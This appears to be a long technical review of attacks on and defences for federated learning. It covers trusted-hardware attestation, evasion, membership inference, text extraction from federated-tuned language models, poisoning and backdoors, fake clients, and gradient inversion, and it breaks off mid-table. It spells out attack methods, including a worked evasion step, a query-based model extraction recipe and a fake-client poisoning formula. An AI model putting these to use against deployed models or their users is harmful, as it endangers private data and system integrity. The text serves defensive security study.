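A client can inspect the model but cannot learn from it what the server does with the client's update. Trusted execution environments, the protected hardware in which Google now trains Gboard models, let a device check the server's program too. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program running inside it. In the system that *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes, the operator publishes the program and its fingerprint in advance, and a device sends data only if the attestation matches the published fingerprint.

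A match is of little value if the operator can quietly approve another program for selected users. Google's design, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), therefore adds a public log, run by an independent non-profit, from which no one can remove entries. Devices can require proof that the log contains both the server program and the policy governing how their data may be used. Outsiders can then list every program and policy that a device could ever accept. A malicious operator or an intruder would have to publish a harmful program before using it, and a merely curious employee couldn't read the data in the protected memory.

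The hardware also addresses the problem of fake clients, which *Confidential Federated Computations* lists among the weaknesses of purely cryptographic aggregation. When an attested program adds all the noise, protection no longer depends on the honesty of the other clients. InfoQ (2025) reports that in Google's system for discovering new words people type, the program adds noise before it picks out the frequent words.

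The guarantees depend on the hardware. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says they are "subject to the correctness of" the processors from AMD, Intel and others. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) acknowledge that researchers regularly find side channels in this hardware, and they expect more to be found. Side channels are indirect signs of a program's activity that can undermine the hardware's protection.

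Their remedy, which Google announced in May 2026, combines both kinds of protection. Each phone encrypts its contribution and sends it in a single message, and the server adds up the contributions without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total. Even someone who broke into the protected memory would not find any individual's data. But this system computes aggregate statistics, at first about how well Android's safety features work, and doesn't train models. Gboard's training still relies on the hardware to keep the phones' examples secret.

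*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that the log's operator could tamper with it or show different versions to different people, unless readers compare what they see or independent witnesses verify it. Some newer systems avoid this problem by running the log inside trusted hardware. In either case, the surrounding system must ensure that every relevant event reaches the log that users inspect.

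Trusted hardware doesn't guarantee that the server stays available. A round can continue without a few phones, but a federation with one server stops when that server fails. The operator can keep copies of the server on other machines, but an attacker who breaks into any copy that can read updates or send out models gains the same powers as on the original.

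## The case that the damage is done at prediction

Even an honest server running in trusted hardware eventually releases a model. People who never took part in the training can then query it, and if it runs on their phones they can copy it. Training takes days or weeks, but copies of the model can stay in use for years, and nobody can recall them all. Attackers can therefore try better attacks on the model that were invented after its release.

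Backdoors also do their harm at prediction, so a threat model that stops at the last training round leaves out most of the people they harm.

Surveys differ on whether prediction belongs in a threat model for federated learning. The argument for leaving it out is that a deployed model faces much the same attacks however it was trained. Lyu and colleagues exclude it. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) includes a deployment stage. Its table of threats marks robustness at that stage "N/A", but its text describes attacks there that cause wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues insist that prediction is an important part of federated learning.

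Terminology adds to the confusion, because many papers call the prediction phase "inference", which is also the word for deducing private data. Rafi, Noor and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Privacy-Preserving in Federated Learning*, write that most privacy attacks occur during the inference phase. But the attacks they list include reconstructing training examples from gradients, which happens during training, so their statement is poor evidence that prediction is the weakest phase.

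Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, give a practical reason to include prediction in a threat model. Studies of poisoning often assume that the attacker controls 10% to 25% of clients, which for a phone keyboard would mean many millions of phones. An evasion attack needs only one current or former client.

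### Evasion on a two-feature classifier

Suppose a spam filter measures two features of an email, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, $x_1$, is how much sales language the email contains, and the second, $x_2$, is how closely it resembles the recipient's earlier mail. The filter computes the score $z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$ and blocks the email if the score is above zero. An advertisement with features (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the filter blocks it.

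Training changes a model's weights to reduce its error. An evasion attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the error. In its one-step form, the attacker computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

where $L$ is the error on the correct answer and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any feature (not the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy). With the standard loss, the gradient for a spam email is $(p-1)$ times the weights, where $p$ is the probability of spam that the filter assigns. A score of 0.3 corresponds to $p = 0.574$, so the gradient is −0.426 × (2, −1) = (−0.85, 0.43). Only the signs matter: the attacker should lower the first feature and raise the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the email becomes (0.45, 0.55) and scores 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.15. It now reaches the inbox.

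The score fell by 0.15 × (2 + 1) = 0.45, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With many features that sum is large, so a tiny change to each feature can move the score a lot. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing each value by 0.03 can move the score by 0.92.

A client can read the signs of the weights directly from the shared model. An outsider who sees only scores could find them by changing one feature at a time, which takes two extra queries for the email and 3,072 for the photograph. The outsider could also train a substitute model and alter an input to fool it. The same input often fools the real model too, which researchers call transfer. Neural networks aren't linear, so attackers usually take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and pull the input back whenever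 it moves too far from the original.

### Evasion between clients

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of what clients gain from their inside knowledge. Forty clients with uneven data trained models for 150 rounds to classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) and pictures of celebrities (CelebA), and to recognise fake news. Each client then attacked the others with inputs it had altered using its own copy of the model. For comparison, an outsider attacked the clients using a second model, trained in the same way from a different random start.

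They also tested adversarial training, the standard defence, in which clients add altered inputs with correct labels to their training data. The table gives the share of altered inputs that the victims' models still classified correctly.

| Task | Ordinary training, outsider attacks | Ordinary training, client attacks | Adversarial training, outsider attacks | Adversarial training, client attacks |
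|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 0% | 77% | 30% |
| CelebA | 13% | 0% | 69% | 18% |
| Fake news | 25% | 0% | 61% | 0% |

Without a defence, an outsider's attack on CIFAR-10 works almost as well as a client's. The client's advantage appears once the model has been hardened, because the client holds the hardened model and can search it for remaining weaknesses. Few real outsiders could train a substitute model as close as the one in the test without the clients' data, so the client's real advantage is probably larger.

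Kim and colleagues then gave each client a somewhat different, personalised model, so that an attacker no longer held an exact copy of the victim's model. Combined with adversarial training, this raised accuracy under attack by a client from 30% to 48% on CIFAR-10. But accuracy on unaltered pictures, which had reached 93% with ordinary federated training, fell from 80% to 66%.

Xiong and colleagues studied a similar situation with 10 or 100 clients, in which the attacker and the victim each use a locally adjusted version of the shared model. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Undefended models correctly classified fewer than 1% of the altered pictures in each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers.

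They also derive a limit on the difference between the attacker's and the victim's errors on an altered picture. The limit grows with the difference between the two clients' mixes of classes, so attacks should transfer best between clients with similar data. (The printed formula sums signed differences, which always cancel, so it makes sense only with absolute values.) The experiments showed a moderate correlation between similarity and transfer, but differences between clients gave little protection, because accuracy stayed below 1% even when their data were very uneven.

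Uneven data also weakened the defence. With adversarial training, models classified 78% to 84% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when clients had evenly shuffled data, but only 45% to 49% when the data was uneven. A learned filter that weakens the parts of a picture that attacks exploit raised accuracy with uneven data to between 50% and 57%.

The harm from evasion depends on who supplies the input. A keyboard user who types something odd gets a bad suggestion and harms nobody else. In a federation of banks, an employee could use their bank's copy of the fraud detector to design payments that pass the other banks' checks, and this preparation would leave no trace in the training rounds.

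### Membership inference on the finished model

A model usually makes smaller errors on records from its training set than on new records of the same kind. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 for one record and 0.60 for another, the losses are −ln 0.98 = 0.02 and −ln 0.60 = 0.51. In the simplest membership attack, the attacker sets a threshold, such as the average loss on the training data, and guesses that every record with a lower loss was in the training set. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training set has the same disease.

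*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) sets out the usual test for a federated model. The attacker can query the finished model and knows its architecture, the training settings and the number of clients, but not which client might have held the record. The test mixes records from the clients' combined data with records from the same distribution that no client used. If the distributions differed, the attacker could succeed just by noticing that one group is newer or written in a different style.

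Average accuracy can make these attacks look more useful than they are. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients were in the training set. An attack that flags 60% of them and 40% of the others is right about 600 people and wrong about 3,600. Another attack that flags only 10% of them and 0.1% of the others is right about 100 people and wrong about 9. The second attack is far more dangerous to the people it flags. Researchers therefore increasingly report how many members an attack finds at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%.

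*Res-MIA* (Zare, 2026) attacked a finished federated image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The attack needs no training of its own and exploits the model's sensitivity to fine detail. It reached an AUC of up to 0.88, so in the best case it ranked a random training image above a random image from outside the training set 88% of the time. That shows a real leak, but AUC doesn't measure how many training images the attack identifies when false alarms must be rare.

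*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) uses that stricter measure to test an attack on genetic data from a 2025 NIST challenge. Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker could query the models, held some extra records, and knew the training records of one client that was helping it. It combined the outputs of seven simple attacks with the loss, and used that client's records to learn how much weight to give each.

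This attack found 30.77% of members, with at most 1% false positives, when training used differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 200$, and none when $\varepsilon$ was 10. An $\varepsilon$ of 200 is worthless as a formal guarantee because $e^{200}$ has 87 digits. Even $\varepsilon = 10$ allows a factor of about 22,000, but the noise was enough to defeat this attack. The test was small, with 73 records in its blind part, and a model trained on so many variants and so few records is likely to memorise. The attacker also queried each client's own model rather than the combined model that a federation would release, where averaging might weaken the signal.

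Former clients have another advantage over ordinary users if they saved the shared model from several rounds. *United We Defend* (2026) tests attacks that track a record's loss or the model's confidence across rounds and use the slope to infer whether the record was in the training data. Clients can also poison the model during training to make membership easier to infer. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), attackers on a federation trained on the Texas100 dataset guessed membership correctly 64% of the time when they only observed, and 90% when they also sent malicious updates.

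### Federated tuning of language models

Large language models leak much more about the small datasets used to fine-tune them than about the web pages used to pretrain them. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that most pages appear too few times in pretraining for the model to memorise them. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, may reduce memorisation but doesn't remove it. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reached an AUC of 0.775 against models tuned this way, though not in a federated setting. Its improved attacks use the public pretrained model as a reference. A common phrase has a low loss under both models, so a sharp drop in loss after fine-tuning is better evidence than a low loss alone that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

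An attacker may also be able to extract the training text itself. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four clients tune Llama models on company emails for 60 rounds, using each email only once. After each round, they gave the shared model the first 80% of each of 100 emails and had it write the rest. The eight-billion-parameter model completed 0.4% of emails almost word for word in the first ten rounds and 1.6%, or about 16 of 1,000, in rounds 41 to 50. A one-billion-parameter model completed 0.5% in those later rounds. Some of these endings may have been standard signatures or disclaimers.

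A client can do better by comparing two successive shared models. Suppose the model's probability for the next word "Tuesday" rises from 0.10 to 0.20 after a round, while that of "tomorrow" falls from 0.50 to 0.45. "Tomorrow" is still more likely, but the rise suggests that somebody's data contained "Tuesday". The attack multiplies each probability by a weight that increases with the change in that probability. If the weight is $e^{\text{change}/0.1}$, "Tuesday" gets 0.20 × 2.72 = 0.54 and "tomorrow" gets 0.45 × 0.61 = 0.27, so the attacker now picks "Tuesday". With the eight-billion-parameter model, this increased leakage by 21.4%.

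These results are limited evidence about the released model. Guo and colleagues tested each shared model on emails from the round just before, when its memory of them was freshest. A user of the final model would be looking for text that the model may have last trained on fifty rounds earlier, and would have no earlier version to compare it with.

The exchange of updates can also leak far more than the finished model does. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report almost 100% accuracy in most of their tests when a curious server reads a client's gradients from one round. They found that attacks based on loss work poorly on the same kind of system. For language models without secure aggregation, the greater danger to privacy seems to come before release.

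### Model inversion and model extraction

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to work out private features of a person or to produce a typical example of a class. In the spam filter above, someone who knows that an email has $x_2 = 0.4$ and a score of 0.3 can solve for the missing feature: $x_1 = (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6$. The same calculation works for emails that were never in the training data, so a successful inversion doesn't prove that the model memorised anything. With images, the attacker can search for a picture that the model assigns to one class with very high probability. The result may resemble a real person if the class is that person's face, but for a class such as "dog" it is at most a generic dog. Lyu and colleagues make the same point about an attack during training that generates such examples.

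Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. For the spam filter, this takes only three queries if the filter reports its scores. An input of (0, 0) returns the constant, −0.5. An input of (1, 0) returns 1.5, so the first weight is 2. An input of (0, 1) returns −1.5, so the second weight is −1. Extracting a neural network takes far more queries, and the attacker usually gets only an approximate copy. Chen and colleagues describe one attack that trains the copy on the confidence values that the original returns.

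A client that holds the model doesn't need to extract it and can prepare an evasion attack much more easily. Membership inference and model inversion still require guesswork, but the client can compute exact losses as often as it likes, and nobody can monitor its queries. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends making membership attacks less reliable by randomising the confidence values that a model returns. That can help against users of an online service, but someone who holds the parameters can calculate the true values.

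Zhang and colleagues point out that if the finished model stays on a server, users must upload their own data to get a prediction, which may expose their age or health to whoever runs the server. Storing the model on the phone keeps those queries private but exposes its parameters to anyone who can read the phone's storage.

### What user-level differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the main defence for a model that will be distributed to strangers. For its keyboard, Google chose what *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) calls user-level differential privacy, which protects all of one client's examples together. The guarantee applies to the model's parameters, so it also applies to anything later computed from them, including by attacks not yet invented.

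Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Its definition applies to the set of models that would lead an attacker to answer "yes, this user took part", so the chance of a correct yes is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance of a false one, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.994$, the factor is 2.7, so an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms can find at most about 2.7% of the users who took part.

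Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that Google achieved that value for Portuguese in Brazil. More than 12,000 phones trained in each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone trained more than twice. Xu and Zhang call a guarantee strong at $\varepsilon = 1$ and reasonable at 10, provided that $\delta$ is small; for the Brazilian model it is $10^{-10}$. Strong guarantees are harder to achieve with smaller populations, because each phone must train more often and its privacy loss accumulates. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that Google had trained on user data had a formal guarantee.

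Google states many of these guarantees with another measure, $\rho$, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Lower values are again better. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, reported values between 0.2 and 2 for more than twenty models. A standard formula converts $\rho$ to $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

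In the newest published comparison, Daly and colleagues tested an English model trained in trusted hardware, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Its $\rho$ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the English model then in production. Typing speed and the share of suggestions that users changed stayed about the same. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the formula gives $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, so Brazil's earlier guarantee is still stronger than either.

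Because the noise here is Gaussian, $\rho$ gives a more informative limit than the factor $e^{4.7}$, which is about 110 and suggests a weak guarantee. At best, the attacker's task is like telling apart two bell curves whose centres are $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations apart, or 0.66 for $\rho = 0.215$. A cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above the lower centre gives 1% false alarms. It is 1.67 standard deviations above the higher centre, so about 5% of the second curve lies beyond it. At this false-alarm rate, even a perfect attacker could find only about 5% of the users who took part, or about 12% for $\rho = 0.641$.

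The guarantee covers one user at a time. If fifty people in a group chat type the same secret, removing any one person's data leaves forty-nine copies, and the model may still learn it. Hospitals are too few for this form of protection. They can protect individual patients' records instead, but if a patient has many records, all of them need to be counted together.

User-level differential privacy also doesn't stop evasion. It limits how much changing one person's training data can change the model, but it doesn't limit how much altering an input can change a prediction. Even if the spam filter's weights of 2 and −1 revealed nothing about whose email trained it, the altered advertisement would still reach the inbox.

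## How many clients can an attacker really control?

Papers on poisoning usually assume that the attacker controls a large share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier work on spoiling the model assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. In the Gboard training run with 35.5 million available phones, 20% would be 7.1 million phones. Many experiments also include malicious clients in every round, or in a series of rounds that the attacker chooses, although a real server picks clients at random. If attackers can't come close to these conditions, much of the evidence for poisoning has little bearing on federations of phones.

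### The case for much smaller numbers

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, put the plausible share far lower. In a large federation of phones, they expect attackers who rewrite updates to control at most 0.01% of clients. Attackers who only corrupt data might reach 0.1%, because they don't need to break into the phone's software. They based these estimates on earlier surveys and a discussion among specialists at a Google workshop, not on measurements.

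Their reasoning is mostly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or take over a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade Android's malware scanning and device checks, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. Anyone with that much control over other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app might control 10% or more of clients, but could probably take over the server too.

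At $25 each, 0.01% of the Gboard phones would cost about $89,000 and 20% would cost about $178 million. A well-funded attacker could afford the first sum, so controlling 0.01% looks achievable, at least if the phones pass Google's checks.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, at most 50 of which trained in each round. With plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% rewrote their updates. When the server clipped updates, attacks at these shares lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and this mostly held even with 1% of clients malicious. More elaborate robust aggregation rules had no clear advantage over clipping. Limiting how much data each client could train on also defended effectively against data poisoning, because the attacker needs a lot of mislabelled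 data to produce a large update.

Clipping works here because it ties the attacker's influence to the share of clients they control. If no update can be larger than $L$ and all clients count equally, an attacker who controls a share $p$ of the clients in a round can move the average by at most $pL$. That limit is $0.2L$ for 20% of clients and $0.0001L$ for 0.01%.

Plain averaging did worse than the paper's verdict of "highly robust" suggests. According to the introduction, an attacker controlling 0.01% of clients cut accuracy on a handwriting dataset from 83.4% to 73.4%, though the results section puts the drop at about 2 points. On a dataset of shopping records, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4%, a serious loss when only one client in ten thousand is malicious. The paper also scores each attack by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruined the model near the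 end would barely affect the score. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, object that security depends on such worst cases, since a single malicious client can do great damage if the server picks it in one of the last rounds.

The study doesn't test backdoors, so its conclusions don't extend to them. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though it fails to degrade an undefended model.

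### The chance of being picked

Suppose a server picks $n$ of $N$ clients at random and $M$ of the $N$ are malicious. It picks at least one malicious client with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-M}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \;\approx\; 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{M}{N}\Big)^{n}$$

where the approximation holds if the round is a small part of a large population. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 clients per round, the probability is 0.5%. An attacker would get into two or three of the 500 rounds that Shejwalkar and colleagues ran on handwriting. In a Gboard round with 6,500 phones, the probability is 48%, so the attacker would get into more than 1,400 of the 3,000 rounds.

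Under plain averaging, a malicious phone can make up for its smaller weight in a larger round by enlarging its update. Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that bigger rounds strengthened this kind of attack. The fairly mild effects they found under plain averaging are therefore weak evidence about rounds as large as Gboard's. The results for clipping should apply better to such rounds, because clipping limits the attacker's influence according to its share of the round.

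Chen and colleagues' 2026 study of federated learning platforms uses similar arithmetic to argue that earlier attack papers assumed impossible luck, but its examples overstate the point. In them, the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, and an attack lasting five rounds has a 0.001% chance. That is $0.1^5$, the chance that the server picks one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker with ten clients doesn't need the same one every time. The server has about a 67% chance of picking at least one of the ten in any round, and about a 13% chance of doing so five rounds running. The attacker can also wait for a streak. Over 2,000 rounds, even a single client has nearly a 2% chance of being picked five times in a row, and an attacker with ten clients is almost certain to have at least one picked in each of five consecutive rounds.

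Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 clients to have four or more malicious clients in a round with 99% probability. In fact 69 are enough, because the server can't pick the same client twice in one round. The figure of 71 would be correct if it could. Most attackers need far fewer malicious clients per round. Controlling 36 clients gives a 99% chance of having at least one in a round, and controlling 40 gives an average of four. The model replacement attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed one malicious client in one round.

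### Backdoors with one to ten attackers

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are better evidence than these examples. They again used 100 clients and ten picks per round, with random selection and between one and ten malicious clients. The server ran plain FedAvg without a defence. Clients held uneven mixes of classes, slower devices made fewer passes over their data, and clients with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates. Many papers report a backdoor's success rate only after the last round, but Chen and colleagues averaged it over the last tenth of the rounds (200 rounds for images and 50 for text and tables) and also measured how much it fluctuated.

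They compared these runs with idealised ones, in which clients had evenly shuffled data and identical, reliable devices. In the idealised runs, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical runs, success depended heavily on the data:

- On the photographs of CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.
- On Texas hospital records, the attack on rare inputs remained consistently effective. Model replacement, the divided trigger and Neurotoxin, which exploits parameters that change little during training, did much worse.
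- On shopping records, the divided trigger reached a high success rate at one malicious share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. A routine test would have exposed the attack. Model replacement hardly worked at all.

Attack success rates also fluctuated a lot from round to round on both image datasets and both sets of records, and adding malicious clients did not reliably raise them. The attacks that should worry engineers most, such as the rare-input attack on hospital records and the stronger attacks on text, had high success rates and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly.

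These results show that backdoors are less dependable than idealised tests suggest, but they don't show how much the number of attackers matters, because the practical and idealised runs covered the same range of malicious client shares. As the paper defines them, the runs differed in how uneven the clients' data, devices and connections were. The failure of model replacement is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues rule out enlarged updates as unrealistic because they damage ordinary accuracy, but model replacement relies on enlarging updates. The paper doesn't say by what factors they were enlarged.

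They left out the results for untargeted attacks because these were incomplete, so their broad conclusion that researchers overestimate poisoning is based only on backdoor attacks. The lowest share of malicious clients they tested was 1%, which would be 355,000 phones in the Gboard population. That is a hundred times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for attackers who rewrite updates. It remains unclear whether a backdoor would survive at 0.01%.

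### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues tested FedAvg without a defence because most platforms offer little else. The table shows the nine industrial platforms they listed. Krum and Bulyan are robust aggregation rules.

| Platform | Organisation | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Federated | Google | No | Yes | None |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | No | Yes | None |
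| FATE | WeBank | Yes | No | None |
| IBM FL | IBM | Yes | Yes | Krum |
| MindSpore Federated | Huawei | Yes | Yes | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | No | Yes | None |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | No | No | None |
| FederatedScope | Alibaba | No | Yes | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Yes | Yes | None |

FedAvg is the only aggregation rule listed for five of the nine. Five also lack secure aggregation, so their servers could detect an enlarged update.

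The platforms may be less exposed than the last column suggests. Seven of the nine offer differential privacy, and its client-level form includes the clipping that Shejwalkar and colleagues found to work well. But the table shows only what the software can do, and operators may leave any of it switched off. Two of the nine, TensorFlow Federated and FLUTE, are research simulators.

### Fake clients

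An attacker may be able to create fake clients instead of hijacking real phones. Raj P V and colleagues describe this as a Sybil attack, in which one attacker, or a small group, poses as many clients. Cao and Gong point out that free Android emulators can simulate many phones on a single computer, with each one fully under the attacker's control.

Fake clients have no real user's data, so the attack by Cao and Gong needs nothing but the shared model. The attacker creates a useless model $w'$ by choosing its parameters at random. In each round $t$, every fake client sends

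$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

which points from the current model $w_t$ towards the useless one. The factor $\lambda$ was a million in most tests. In federations with 1,000 genuine clients, ten fakes were enough to reduce FedAvg to guessing on all three datasets.

Cao and Gong also tried the trimmed mean, a robust rule that discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. With 100 fake clients, accuracy on shopping records still fell by 32 percentage points, even though the server knew the exact number of fakes. When the server clipped updates as well, the best accuracy it could reach on pictures of clothing was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping. Picking only 1% of clients per round made little difference, because the fakes' average share of a round stayed the same.

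Later attacks of this kind assume even more fake clients. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones. Their attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points across five datasets and nine ways of aggregating updates, eight of them defences. They suggest that an attacker could use a laptop to simulate phones in the training of Google's next-word prediction model.

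*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) says that attackers can't add fake clients to Gboard or Siri on a large scale, but that apps built on third-party software may be vulnerable. Neither side tested this on a real system. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake accounts out, and say that a company that can't do this should fix the problem before deploying federated learning. The Google researchers who added their own devices to Gboard's training were insiders, so their success is weak evidence of whether a stranger's emulators would get in.

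Fake clients are very cheap where they can join the federation. Mozaffari and colleagues consider a federation of traffic cameras or routers and assume that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1. If one device in a hundred runs the target application, the attacker has to buy about 10,000 devices, for $10,000, to control a hundred clients with real data. Any hijacked device can pose as a client, so a hundred fake clients cost $100.

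They also propose a mixture of the two, in which the attacker hijacks a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic pictures to the fakes. They tested all three approaches on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, using a server that took the median of the updates:

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
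| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so a single compromised client was enough to make the fake clients almost as damaging as 200 hijacked ones. That client had only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. The prices are assumptions, but they show that estimates based on the cost of hijacking phones don't apply to a federation that anyone can join.

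Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, doubt that fake clients would get past a server that verifies its clients, and return to malware on real devices. Each infected device uses the shared models it has received to estimate how far it can push its update without standing out. The devices don't communicate with one another, so the attacker needs no command server, which a firewall might detect. The attack got past most of the defences they tried, but they assumed by default that 20% of clients were malicious. In their simulated phone federation, that meant infecting 10,000 of 50,000 devices. Their method makes the attack easier to run once the malware has spread, but the attacker still has to infect the devices.

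### One member in ten

Most of the tests by Mouri and colleagues simulate federations of institutions. Controlling 20% of a federation with 100 members would mean compromising 20 organisations. The researchers object to attacks that need coordination, arguing that it is extremely difficult to breach several well-guarded networks, but independent malware would have to get into the same networks.

An attacker needs fewer breaches in a small federation. One hospital among ten is 10% of the clients, and random selection doesn't keep it out of any round. If the hospital is dishonest from the start, nobody has to break in. *Federated learning under attack*, by Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, tested three kinds of data poisoning with one malicious client in ten. That share is unrealistic for phones but reasonable for a small group of institutions.

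Shejwalkar and colleagues consider even this unlikely, because institutions sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software and risk prosecution if they hack a partner. An intruder would also have to stay in the network and keep altering updates, whereas a typical data breach is over once the thief has copied the data. They therefore tested only data poisoning by an institution's own users, such as a bank's customers, and found that it had no effect even with plain averaging. In their example, all 50 malicious users belong to a single institution out of 50, or 2% of the federation. A dishonest member that makes up a tenth of the federation and rewrites its own updates would be a much stronger attacker. Contracts deter such a member only if the others can identify the cheater, which secure aggregation makes difficult.

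### Attacks on real systems

There appears to be no publicly documented poisoning attack on a deployed federated learning system. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025) promise cases from healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles. They write in the abstract that each case includes documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, but they don't name an attack or a victim there.

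Google has trained keyboard models on users' phones for years, so the lack of a known attack is some evidence that poisoning is harder, or less rewarding, than the experiments suggest. The evidence is weak because a victim might never notice a backdoor, or even a loss of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without an attack.

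## How much private data do real updates reveal?

An attacker can recover private data from a single update if it contains enough information to rebuild the examples behind it. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the pilot and concluded that the providers' model weights might contain sensitive information. It found that gradient inversion would be difficult but could let one participant reconstruct private information from the other. According to the paper, the project did not continue beyond the pilot as a result.

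They argue that such decisions need better evidence about when the attack works. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in the answer. But they gave the attacker most of the advantages an honest-but-curious server could have.

### Images

In most of their tests, the client trained on a single picture for a single step, and the server had the picture's label. Neither secure aggregation nor noise protected the update. The server then searched for a picture whose gradient matched the client's.

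They also improved the attack. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer by their mean and spread in the current batch. The client keeps running averages of these statistics and returns them with its update. With the usual settings, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current value. Suppose the server sent out an average of 2.0 and gets back 2.3. Earlier attacks used 2.3 as a clue to the client's data, but the server can work out the exact value:

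$$\frac{2.3 - 0.9 \times 2.0}{0.1} = 5.0$$

The search can then favour pictures that would produce a mean of 5.0. The calculation is exact only after a single local step.

A failed search might mean that the gradient lacked the information, or only that the search got stuck. To help distinguish the two, Valadi and colleagues built a feasibility probe, which uses the true picture and so is a tool for testers, not attackers. It starts from random noise $x_0$ and moves in a straight line to the client's picture $x^*$:

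$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^*$$

At points along the line, the probe takes a small step towards the picture, measures how much the mismatch between the two gradients falls, and then tries ten random steps of the same length. If the step towards the picture lowers the mismatch by 0.02 and the best random step lowers it by 0.03, a search guided by the mismatch would not be especially likely to move towards the picture. The probe's score is the share of cases in which the best random step lowers the mismatch more than the step towards the picture does. If the step towards the picture were no better than a random one, the best of ten random steps would beat it about ten times in eleven, for a score of 0.91.

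The table gives the scores for three object detectors, which find and label the things in a photograph. YOLOv8-nano and RetinaNet each have two scores, one with statistics from the current batch and one with fixed statistics. DETR has one score because it ran only with fixed statistics.

| Detector | Score, current statistics | Score, fixed statistics | Result of the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
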